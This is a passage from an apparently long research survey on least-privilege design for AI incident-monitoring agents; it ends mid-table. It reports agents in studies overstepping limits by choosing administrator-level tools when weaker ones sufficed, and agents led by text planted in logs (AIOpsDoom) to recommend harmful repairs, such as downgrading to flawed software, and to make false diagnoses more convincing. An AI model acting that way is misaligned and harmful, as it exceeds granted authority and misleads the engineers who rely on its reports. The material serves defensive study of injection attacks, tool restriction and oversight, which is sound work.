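Pasquini and colleagues did tailor their text. It described a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair, rather than giving the agent an order. The repair would add an untrusted source of software, return a program to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. An automated tool called AIOpsDoom delivers the attack by exploring a site's public pages, then sending malformed requests that contain the text. These requests usually cause enough errors to trigger an alert, which starts the agent.

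The researchers attacked every combination of three demonstration applications, two agent designs and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) with three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 resulting combinations five times. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. By contrast, ten standard injection texts all failed against the combination that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those runs.

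The 90% figure measures what the agents advised. The agents had a shell, but an attack counted as successful if the repair the agent submitted matched the attacker's, whether or not it was carried out. A separate language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. Taking away the shell would not have stopped an agent from recommending the attacker's repair.

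The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server. The agent looked up the server's exact version, which an outsider might not know, and included it in its report. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest.

Attacks were least successful on a hotel booking application, where 82% succeeded. The attacker's text could reach only the traces, which recorded web addresses, and the encoding used in web addresses garbled it. This is some evidence for keeping free text away from the agent. Two detection tools, from Microsoft and Meta, caught none of the planted texts, and a third caught 15%.

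### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes text from fields outsiders can write to, without judging whether the text is hostile. Before the agent goes into service, the tool finds these fields by sending requests that contain a unique marker string and searching the telemetry for it. A language model then writes a template for each kind of record to separate those fields from the rest.

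When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces the value in each untrusted field with a label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 40 errors. The original logs stay unchanged for engineers to read.

The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. However, they didn't design new attacks to get around the defence, and the defence found the untrusted fields with the same method the attack used to reach them. Any field the marker never reached would have no template, so its text would go straight to the agent. The defence also doesn't cover other material the agent might read, such as a support ticket or a compromised tool's output.

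A test without attacks measured how much AIOpsShield reduces the agent's ability to do its job. The agent attempted 12 tasks involving faults, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without. The test is too small to rule out a moderate loss, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both set-ups, so those tasks could not have shown any loss. The faults were wrongly set network ports and a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading anything a customer typed.

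Security monitoring is different because the outsider's text is often the evidence. If someone hides a database command in a web address, replacing the address with a label removes both the planted instruction and the sign of the attack. A security monitoring agent would need another program to examine the original field and report, for example, that it contained a database command. For the payments company, labels should work well for failed payments and slow queries, but less well for refund fraud if the reasons customers give are part of the pattern.

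As another defence, Bilal and colleagues recommend comparing signals from different sources. If the logs contain a line attributing a rise in errors to the web server, the agent or a separate program can check the server's metrics before accepting that explanation. An attacker can still affect some metrics by sending many requests, but can't easily write a diagnosis into them.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

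An agent may also use more authority than a task requires when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases and healthcare. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, a user asks for a higher request limit on a test system. The agent could either change that system's settings or use an administrator's override that skips the usual checks.

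Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool in more than 30% of the scenarios while a weaker one remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

These rates come from tests in which every weaker tool failed the first time an agent called it, with a temporary error such as a lost connection, and would have worked on a second try. The stronger tools worked immediately. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A monitoring agent is likely to encounter such errors because it does much of its work while systems are failing. Infrastructure tasks, the closest to monitoring, produced some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

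Yang and colleagues then tried to change this behaviour. A prompt that told agents to prefer weaker tools, and to retry at the same level before moving up, reduced the use of stronger ones, but less so once the weaker tools began to fail. Training agents on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarding them for finishing the task with weaker tools, worked better. It lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on tests of general ability.

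Ordinary safety training did not have the same effect. Yang and colleagues trained two other models to refuse harmful requests, and both then refused far more of them. But one model's use of stronger tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Using an administrator's override for a legitimate request doesn't look harmful, so a model may learn nothing about it from this training.

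Even after the specialised training, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool than it needed in more than a quarter of the scenarios. If the payments company withholds the stronger tools, the model cannot use them and the rate is zero. However, the scenarios were designed so that a weaker tool was always enough, and in a real incident it may not be.

### Did any experiment vary the agent's permissions?

Shah argues that an agent which can only read logs and describe resources can't be made to widen permissions or run an attacker's program, whatever text it reads. This follows from the design if the read tools are read-only and no other program acts on the agent's output. LogJack did not test the claim, because it gave every agent the same five tools and changed only the instructions across its three prompts.

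*NetInjectBench* (2026) comes closest to testing permissions directly. It ran the same attacks on agents that operate computer networks, using three models and several kinds of protection. The unprotected agents made 186 unsafe configuration changes. Adding only safety instructions to the prompt reduced these to 50. A fixed list of permitted tools that excluded the configuration-change tool also prevented many of these failures.

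The list did not stop attacks that aimed to expose sensitive information. It still included a tool that reads the network's layout, and the agents performed the unsafe read in 100% of those attacks, the same as with no protection. The sample was small, since the unprotected agents made only 12 unsafe reads. But the result fits the design argument that removing a write tool prevents the write and leaves every permitted read available to the attacker.

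NetInjectBench's scores count unsafe actions, so they do not show how often an agent gave a false diagnosis. The other experiments suggest that removing tools would not prevent false diagnoses. Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools, and planted text still corrupted up to 96% of its summaries. Comparing that figure with the 90% for AIOpsDoom would not show the effect of permissions, because the two studies used different models, attacks and tasks.

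None of these experiments did everything a direct test would require. Such a test would give one model the same planted text and instructions under several sets of permissions, and record the damage done, the data exposed and whether the report was wrong. It would also need runs without planted text, because the agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied dismissed many real attacks when nobody was trying to deceive them.

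Such a test could also show whether restrictions make false diagnoses more or less common, which is hard to predict. An agent with fewer read tools has fewer ways to check planted explanations, so it may accept more of them. But the agent that looked up the web server's version had enough access to investigate, and used it to support the attacker's explanation.

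## Experiments on what restrictions cost in task performance

An agent with fewer tools may solve fewer problems even when nobody is attacking it. To measure the loss, the team can give the agent the same tasks with and without a particular tool and compare how often it succeeds. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define a tool's necessity as this difference:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

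These experiments compare an agent's task performance with and without a tool, keeping its other tools the same. The experimenter has to remove the tool, which is practical in a test system that resets after each run. Records of past use are a poor substitute, because an agent may often use a tool it could do without.

Suppose the payments agent can read error logs in two ways, from the live log store or from copies in cloud storage. The company recreates past incidents in a test system and runs the agent 100 times with each set of tools. These results are invented:

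| Log tools the agent has | Runs in which it finds the cause |
|---|---|
| Both | 90 of 100 |
| Only the copies | 87 of 100 |
| Only the live logs | 89 of 100 |
| Neither | 12 of 100 |

The live log tool has a necessity of 0.03 when the agent also has the copies, but 0.77 without them. A team that tested each tool separately would conclude that it could remove either one, but removing both would severely impair the agent.

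Small differences are also hard to tell from chance. If each set of tools gets 100 runs, a fall from 90 successes to 87 is compatible with a true effect anywhere between a loss of about 12 points and a gain of about 6. The team would need roughly 1,100 runs with each set of tools to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%. Most experiments in this field are much smaller, so they can rule out large losses but not small ones.

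### Removing tools that agents did not need

Luo and colleagues tried this on 325 tasks from three benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench (in which the agent also deals with a user) and ToolEmu (in which a language model imitates the tools' responses). Their results are averages over four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

One of their cases is close to a monitoring agent's work. An operations assistant has to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With all 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, it succeeded 93% of the time. Its success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading files and to 8% without the tool for filing reports. Removing the command-line terminal, or the tools for deleting files or sending email, made no difference beyond noise.

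When the terminal was available, the assistant used it to search the logs in 31% of runs, so past use would have made it seem necessary. Without the terminal, the assistant read mirrored copies of the same logs. This is the most direct evidence on whether the agent needs the shell that the payments team wanted to grant, and it suggests that the agent could manage without one. But the result depends on the mirrored copies, and a company without them would have to build a log tool first.

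Because 47 tools have too many combinations to test them all, Luo and colleagues ran 512 trials per benchmark and trained a model on the results to predict whether an agent could complete a task with any given set of tools. They then grouped similar tasks and chose one set of tools for each group. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing tools.

| How the tools were chosen | Tasks completed | Tools available, on average | High-risk tools within an attacker's reach |
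|---|---|---|---|
| Everything granted | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| From records of past use (RoleMiner) | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| By disabling tools that a risk check flags | 70.9% | 17.4 | 44.9% |
| By handwritten rules (Progent) | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| By testing what happens without them (PRISM) | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

The last column gives the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point, assuming the attacker controls one tool's output and can pass it to any other tool that accepts it. This measure resembles the closure of an agent's credentials, except that it counts tools.

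The method of choosing which tools to remove mattered more than the number removed. Choosing by past use lowered task success by 15 points because it removed tools that agents needed only rarely. It also left more than half of the high-risk tools within reach because agents used them often. PRISM's ratio of removed to remaining tools was more than twice as high, yet it lowered task success by only 1.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

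The restrictions also protected against injected instructions. In 486 AgentDojo attacks, agents with every tool carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 20.5% under Progent and 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that required write access. An advisory agent has few such tasks, so it should fail even less often.

An average loss of 1.2 points, or about four tasks in 325, could still matter a great deal to a monitoring team, because those four might be the unusual incidents for which the company most wants help. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so their estimates may overstate how much access an agent can do without. If new kinds of task become common and nobody updates the permissions, the success rate will fall.

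### Granting tools for one step or for a few minutes

A team can also keep a dangerous tool out of the model's tool list until a step needs it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a gate that recalculates the list at every step. A tool that can change something appears only if it is on the best route to the goal and a trusted step has already established that the agent may use it. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until someone has confirmed the recipient.

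The gate was tested in June 2026 on 80 tasks written for the study, with seven models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each task came with three differently worded injections, for 240 attacks per model. The baseline was a filter that also showed only the next useful tools but ignored risk. Every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials with the filter and in none with the gate. With either system, every model completed all the tasks that legitimately required a high-risk tool.

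The identical 25% attack rate across seven models comes from the benchmark's design, in which the filter exposed the dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks. The perfect completion rate is also little evidence of how restrictions affect performance, because a scripted agent with all 100 or so tools completed every task too in a separate test. The tasks would reveal a tool withheld by mistake but not a subtler loss, such as a worse diagnosis. The gate's protection also depends on where the authorisation comes from. When Iyer and Babu allowed the injected text to supply a forged authorisation, the attack rate returned to 25%.

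*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes a different approach, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and temporarily borrows more within limits set by its owner. Each loan drains a budget that refills over time, and the agent loses the extra permissions when the loan expires or the budget runs out. The agent can see how much each permission drains from the budget and can return a permission early.

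The price per minute is the total power of the borrowed permissions multiplied by a factor for how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside. The factor is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two, and the system never grants the third.

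Suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository after reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to the repository opens a channel to the outside. If the agent borrows both kinds of access for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it only reads for six minutes, adds write access for the next six and then returns both, it uses 93 units, including a small penalty for asking twice.

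No experiment has yet shown that a model would choose the cheaper plan. Parkinson and colleagues generated the example with a short simulation and state that it is not an empirical result, so their proposal has no success or attack rates to compare with PRISM's. They suggest an experiment on AgentDojo and on the scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, where many agents picked stronger tools than they needed. To test whether seeing prices alone changes what agents do, it would compare agents that see no prices, agents with only an instruction to prefer weaker tools, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget.

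For the payments company, temporary access is most useful for reading. The agent could have permanent access to its usual logs and get access to others for up to an hour during an investigation, so the team would not have to predict every record it might need.

### Does separating reading from writing make an agent better?

Yang, Chen and colleagues claim in *AOI* (March 2026) that restrictions improve an agent's performance, which is a stronger claim than any of those above. Their system divides cloud incident handling among four components. The Observer plans the investigation and never interacts with the system directly. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor makes changes, using only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. The Compressor summarizes the results, and these summaries are the Observer's only source of information about the system.

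The evaluation of AOI used AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in three demonstration applications running on live Kubernetes clusters. In each of its 86 tasks, the agent has to say whether anything is wrong (detection), name the faulty component (localisation), classify the cause (root cause analysis) or repair the fault (mitigation). The evaluation compared AOI with the benchmark's own simple reference agent and with STRATUS, an earlier system of several cooperating agents. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini.

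| Task type | Number of tasks | Reference agent | STRATUS | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 32 | 25.0% | 78.1% | 90.6% |
| Localisation | 28 | 9.5% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Root cause analysis | 13 | 7.7% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Mitigation | 13 | 7.7% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| All | 86 | 14.7% | 43.0% | 58.1% |

AOI solved 50 tasks and STRATUS solved 37, but each result comes from a single run and can vary considerably by chance. When Yang and colleagues ran AOI five times with another model, Qwen3-14B, it solved between 27 and 36 tasks. AOI's advantage is probably real, though, because it solved an average of 38.6% of tasks over those runs, while STRATUS averaged 22.1%.

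The cause of the advantage is much less certain. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, which they argue forces the agent to gather evidence before it changes anything, whereas STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early and damaged the system further. This plausibly explains the mitigation results, but they do not report how often such premature repairs occurred.

It explains the other gains less well. AOI also has a two-part memory, which keeps a detailed account of the last step and short summaries of earlier ones, and it compresses long outputs before the Observer reads them. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement in root cause analysis to the memory. Any of these features could have helped with detection, where the agent only has to notice that something is wrong.

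The claim that separation improves capability is a hypothesis that fits the results in *AOI*, but the paper does not test it. A test would have to change the separation and leave everything else alone. The experiments that remove components vary the Observer's training and the plans supplied to it, but every version keeps the same separation, and the appendices contain no such test either.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that a company seems able to take direct access away from the component that decides what to recommend without ruining its decisions. AOI's Observer had no direct access to the system it was diagnosing, and AOI still outperformed the other two. But AOI as a whole can still act, because the Observer can send the Executor to work, and its effective authority includes whatever the 47 command patterns permit.

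AOI also shows that an agent can investigate too much. After Yang and colleagues trained the Observer on successful investigations, it took about 11 steps per localisation task instead of about 2. Each version attempted 22 such tasks five times. Six tasks were solved only by the untrained version, and two only by the trained one. In one task, the untrained version correctly traced the fault to the advertising service after two steps. The trained version kept looking, found that the product catalogue was also affected, and blamed the catalogue. Luo and colleagues similarly found a few cases in which extra tools lowered success by giving the agent more choices. Narrower read access may sometimes help an agent, but neither result shows how to predict when it will.

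### What an advice-only agent gives up

Mitigation accounts for 13 of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks. An agent that may only advise cannot complete those 13, so it loses at most 15% of the benchmark. The actual loss is smaller because no agent solved all 13. If the agent's results on the other tasks stay the same, the loss is as follows.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Repairs among them | Left for an advice-only agent |
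|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with GPT-4o-mini | 37 (43.0%) | 3 | 34 (39.5%) |
| AOI with GPT-4o-mini | 50 (58.1%) | 7 | 43 (50.0%) |
| Reference agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 (57.0%) | 10 | 39 (45.3%) |

The reference agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger of the two models, loses the most performance without write access because it was the best at repairs. Withholding write access may therefore reduce performance more as models improve.

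However, the calculation gives no credit for a correct recommendation unless the agent also carries it out. One of AOI's runs shows how much of a repair an adviser can do. Someone redeploys a hotel booking application without its storage class, the setting that determines how Kubernetes provides disk space. The databases cannot start, and most of the other programs crash.

The Observer lists the running programs and finds that the databases are waiting. It then checks their disk requests and finds the cause, as Kubernetes reports that the storage class does not exist. The agent proposes recreating the storage class and letting the databases claim their disks again. All the steps so far need only read access. The Executor then creates the storage class, deletes the stuck disk requests and restarts the programs.

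An advisory agent could have given an engineer the same plan. The repair would have waited until somebody acted on it, but a person would have looked at the instruction to delete disk requests before it ran. AIOpsLab doesn't score recommended repairs, so it cannot show how often following the agent's advice would have fixed the fault.

An advice-only agent may also miss some diagnoses. Engineers often find a cause by changing something and watching the result, for example by restarting one copy of a program to see whether its errors stop. Without write access, the agent can only suggest the test and wait. Nobody seems to have measured how many diagnoses depend on such tests. Running AOI on the 73 other tasks with the Executor switched off could help answer this.

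For the payments company, some active tests need very little authority. A tool that sends one harmless request to the refund service and returns the result would let the agent check whether the service responds. The company would have to make sure the request could not create a refund, whatever values the agent supplied.

### Benchmarks that score both diagnosis and repair

The 15% figure reflects how AIOpsLab divides the work into tasks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises AIOpsLab for scoring detection, localisation, root cause analysis and mitigation separately, because in practice each step depends on what the engineer learned and did in earlier steps. In SREGym, an agent gets a live system with a fault, submits a diagnosis and then repairs the system. The 90 problems include hardware and operating system faults, as well as unrelated disturbances that may distract the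 agent.

A language model grades each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began. On a sample of 100, the grades agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. Programs check the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses harder conditions. About sixty faults occur over an hour, with around six active at any time. Nobody tells the agent that an incident has begun. A program starts the agent every two minutes with the alerts so far, and the agent has to work out which alerts belong together, find each cause and repair it before the benchmark removes the fault.

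| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 90 separate problems | About 60 overlapping faults per run |
| Agents | Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | Ten methods, from fixed rules to coding agents |
| Diagnosis | 38.1% to 72.6% | Agents often group the alerts correctly, and some find many of the causes |
| Repair | 40.4% to 78.5% | Agents almost never finish in time |
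| Best overall score | Not combined | 41.3 out of 100 |

The SREGym results suggest that limiting an agent to advice rules out many repairs it could have made, since some agents repaired more than three quarters of the problems. The ranges of diagnosis and repair scores overlap almost completely, so repair was not obviously harder than diagnosis. An agent can sometimes restore a service without fully explaining what went wrong. The repair scores may include such cases, and an advice-only agent would get less credit for them.

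SRE-Marathon, by contrast, suggests that the best agent lost more points by failing to understand faults than it could have lost under a ban on repairs. Each fault is worth up to three equal parts of credit, for grouping its alerts, finding its cause and repairing it, and a later part counts only if the agent earned the earlier ones. An agent that handled the first two parts perfectly and never repaired anything would score 66.7. The best agent scored 41.3 with every repair tool available.

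A small invented example shows how little an agent might lose. Of 60 faults, it groups the alerts correctly for 45, finds the cause of 30 and repairs 3. Its score is

100 × (45 + 30 + 3) / (3 × 60) = 43.3

Without the repairs, the score would be 41.7. The benchmark also halves the score of any run in which the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole application or reading protected secrets. One such attempt would reduce the score from 43.3 to 21.7. Withholding the tools that make changes would prevent some of those attempts, so it could raise the score.

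The benchmarks differ mainly in how much time and attention an agent has for each fault. Faults in SRE-Marathon last only four to twelve minutes, and Tian and colleagues set the failure rate to strain the agent rather than to resemble a typical hour. The low repair scores on SRE-Marathon therefore don't show that agents are bad at repairs when they have time. The payments company probably has a few separate incidents a week, which is closer to SREGym. If so, the company gives up repairs that a good agent could often have made, and relies on an engineer to make them later.

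Neither benchmark has tested a read-only agent. In SREGym, agents inspect and change the cluster through one tool that accepts any Kubernetes command, so removing it would also take away much of what they can read. A fair test would replace it with a read-only version and keep the tools for logs, metrics and traces unchanged. Clark and colleagues already grade diagnoses separately, so the results would show how much diagnosis depends on being able to make changes.

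### Delays, refusals and upkeep

Restrictions also make a system slower, block some legitimate work and need maintenance. The evidence for these costs is uneven.

| Cost | Status | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text for the model to process | Measured | Iyer and Babu: 2,456 tokens per task with the gate, 2,101 without |
| Requests for wider access | Measured | Luo and colleagues: 6.8% of sessions |
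| Wrong set of tools for a task | Measured | Luo and colleagues: 0.8 points of task success |
| Legitimate tasks blocked by a badly set gate | Measured | Iyer and Babu: half of the tasks that needed authorisation |
| An attacker using up the agent's budget | Asserted | Parkinson and colleagues: no test |
| Legitimate combinations of access refused | Asserted | Parkinson and colleagues: no test |
| Work to write and maintain narrow tools | Asserted | No measurement of staff time |
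| Diagnoses lost without active tests | Asserted | No measurement |

How much restrictions slow an agent depends on how many checks a request passes through and whether fixed programs or language models run them. One reference architecture from 2026 takes 27 exchanges to answer a single question. Those exchanges would add about a quarter of a second if each were a 10-millisecond check by a fixed program, but more than a minute if each were a three-second call to a language model. Measured delays differ in the same way. The fixed checks in *CapSeal* and in Sambrook and Sovio's tests took well under half a second, while Koutidis and colleagues' language-model proxy took many times longer. A company that wants quick answers should use fixed programs for most of its checks.

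Restricting tools can also reduce processing, because a model has to read the description of every tool it might use. Iyer and Babu calculated that listing their whole registry at each step would take about 22 times as much text per task as the gate's short lists. The 17% increase in the table is relative to a filter that already kept the list short, so a team moving from a long list of tools to a handful should expect processing to fall.

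Refusals are harder to predict because they depend on settings. The gate that blocked half of the tasks had the same rules as the one that blocked none, and differed only in the penalty for routes that use risky tools. When the penalty was too low, the gate's planner chose a short route through a dangerous tool, the gate withheld that tool, and the task stopped. With a higher penalty, the planner chose a longer route that obtained authorisation first. A team could easily set the penalty too low and conclude that least privilege doesn't work for its agent.

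In 6.8% of cases, PRISM could not reliably determine which set of tools a task needed. It then granted only the tools shared by the two most likely sets and prompted the user to confirm the rest. This would be a minor interruption during the day, but at night nobody would be available to confirm, so the payments agent would have to continue with the smaller set or wake an engineer.

Parkinson and colleagues expect some refusals that no setting can prevent. Their system keeps a record of what an agent has read even after the agent returns the permission, so an agent that has seen both untrusted text and private data cannot write anywhere public for the rest of that session. This rule would block a data leak, but also a legitimate request to copy private code into a public project. The payments agent would have the same problem if the company wanted it to update a public status page after reading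 customers' refund requests. A person could write the update instead, or a second agent could write it from a summary that someone had checked.

The burden of upkeep is the least certain. Luo and colleagues' whole process took about 13 minutes per benchmark with 32 test systems running in parallel, so repeating it after a change in tools would be quick. But the benchmarks already had tasks, resettable systems and a way to judge success, all of which a company would have to build for its own services. Iyer and Babu's gate needs a description of what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and who can authorise it. Two people assigned the risk labels and used the higher one when they disagreed. A mistake in a description can expose a dangerous tool or hide one that the agent needs.

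Narrow tools also go out of date without obvious signs. The payments team's log tool accepts four service names. If the company launches a fifth service, the agent cannot read that service's errors until someone adds its name, and may report that it found nothing wrong. The company could generate the list automatically from its record of running services, but then the agent would gain access to each new service's logs before anyone had checked them for secrets. It would be safer for the launch process to fail until someone either adds the new service to the agent's list or records a decision to leave it out.

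## Delay and human error between recommendation and action

An advisory agent leaves every repair to a person, who may act after most of the money is lost, or act in time but on wrong advice. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because losses continue while the person carefully checks the advice.

### How long people take to stop a theft

The clearest timing data come from decentralised finance. Its services run as smart contracts, so the blockchain records when a theft starts and when somebody stops the contract. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) examined 181 incidents from April 2018 to April 2022. Of the 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause, a function that lets an authorised account halt the contract, but only 51 of those 87 used it within 48 hours.

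| Time from the start of the incident to the pause | Victims that could pause |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 |
| No pause within 48 hours | 36 |

These figures are old and describe an industry that had little automatic detection. Zhou and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, in which losses were lower where "reactive defence" was stronger. That measure combined the time taken to pause with whether anyone disclosed the incident. A second measure, which combined security audits with having a pause function, showed no clear effect. The sample was small and each measure mixes two things, but the result fits the idea that a pause function helps only if somebody uses it quickly.

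*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) provides newer data on who intervenes. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency mechanism could have applied in 601. Somebody used such a mechanism in 130 cases, and Elem and Talmon verified the timing and outcome of 52 of them.

| Who had the power to intervene | Cases | Typical time to contain | Containment success |
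|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a fixed set of keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Containment success seems to mean the share of the money at stake that the intervention saved. The table does not show that slower bodies do better. Two of the five community decisions recovered money that somebody else had already frozen. After thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, the network's operators froze $162 million, and a vote later authorised its return. Five cases are also too few to give a reliable rate, and key holders handled most of the emergencies, so their cases may have been harder to contain.

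The two studies together also don't show that response times fell from hours to 30 minutes, because Zhou and colleagues measured from the start of the attack, while Elem and Talmon measured from the first credible alert. The newer study also has no times for the 471 cases in which nobody intervened.

Some thefts finish before any alert. In 56% of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the attacker used more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to act. In the rest, a pause could at most have protected what the attacker had not yet taken. Cork Protocol, for example, paused its remaining markets within about an hour of an attack in May 2025, but the thief had already emptied the first market.

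A check that runs before each transaction avoids the delay. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, which simulates every transaction against rules that a service has written in advance and drops any that break them. The policy service that could hold a required share of the payments company's treasury key works similarly. Both block only what their rules forbid, so the company still needs a way to respond to anything the rules don't cover.

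### How fast intruders move through company networks

Company networks have no public ledger, so the timing data come from security firms, which sell faster response and choose what to publish. A common measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's average as 1 hour and 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report.

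The time from entry to data theft matters more than the time to reach a second machine, because an intruder who reaches a second machine may not have stolen anything yet. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which investigates breaches, found that attackers in its fastest cases took data out 72 minutes after entry. CrowdStrike reported one intrusion in which data began to leave after four minutes, according to TechRadar's *'This is an AI arms race'*.

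Attackers' use of AI agents is shortening these times further. In Nicole (2026), *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes full intrusions that take minutes, with 26 tracked in 30 days. Columbus reports that an agent completed an attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a metric because its executives think there is almost no gap left to measure.

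The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure published the timing of its response to an attack in September 2026. AI agents carried out most of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect it, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total, so a better monitoring agent would have saved almost no time. The institute relies on volunteers who had to meet in person, so a company with paid staff on call should respond faster. But a company should still measure how long each stage of its response takes before it buys an agent to speed up detection.

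Many intrusions are slow. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders in cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Waiting half an hour for an engineer adds little to those times, and an agent that notices the intruder a week earlier helps far more than one that can act by itself. But an intrusion that looks minor can quickly become serious. Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group, and the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in.

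Delay therefore matters most to the payments company when money is already leaving. An engineer who responds in 30 minutes is quick by the standards of Elem and Talmon's cases, but an attacker could still send fraudulent payouts throughout that time.

### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people act on a system's incorrect advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

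The most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), evaluated a Microsoft product that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and gave each a queue of 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in that order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

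The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious", both with plausible reasons attached.

| What the agent decided | Correct answers or errors by analysts | With the agent's verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged malicious | Agreed | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
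| Correctly judged harmless | Agreed | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Wrongly judged malicious | Made the same error | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Wrongly judged harmless | Made the same error | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When a verdict wrongly labeled a malicious email safe, 46% of analysts missed the email, compared with 17% of analysts who saw no verdict. Wrongly labeling a safe email malicious had no clear effect. Analysts who saw verdicts spent more time on malicious emails, so they may have taken a "malicious" label as a reason to investigate and a "safe" label as a reason to move on. The two groups also saw the emails in different orders, so the verdicts may not explain the whole difference.

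It was reasonable for the analysts to trust the reassurance, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was true of their queues. But that figure is an average over ordinary emails. An attacker who can steer the agent, as in the log experiments, chooses which cases it gets wrong, and an analyst who trusts the verdict in those cases helps the attacker.

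Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent judges harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. His rates suggest, though, that skipping these emails does more harm than he acknowledges if the agent makes mistakes. If 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent recognises 80 of them, analysts never review the other 20.

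| Arrangement | Missed among the 80 it recognises | Missed among the 20 it dismisses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
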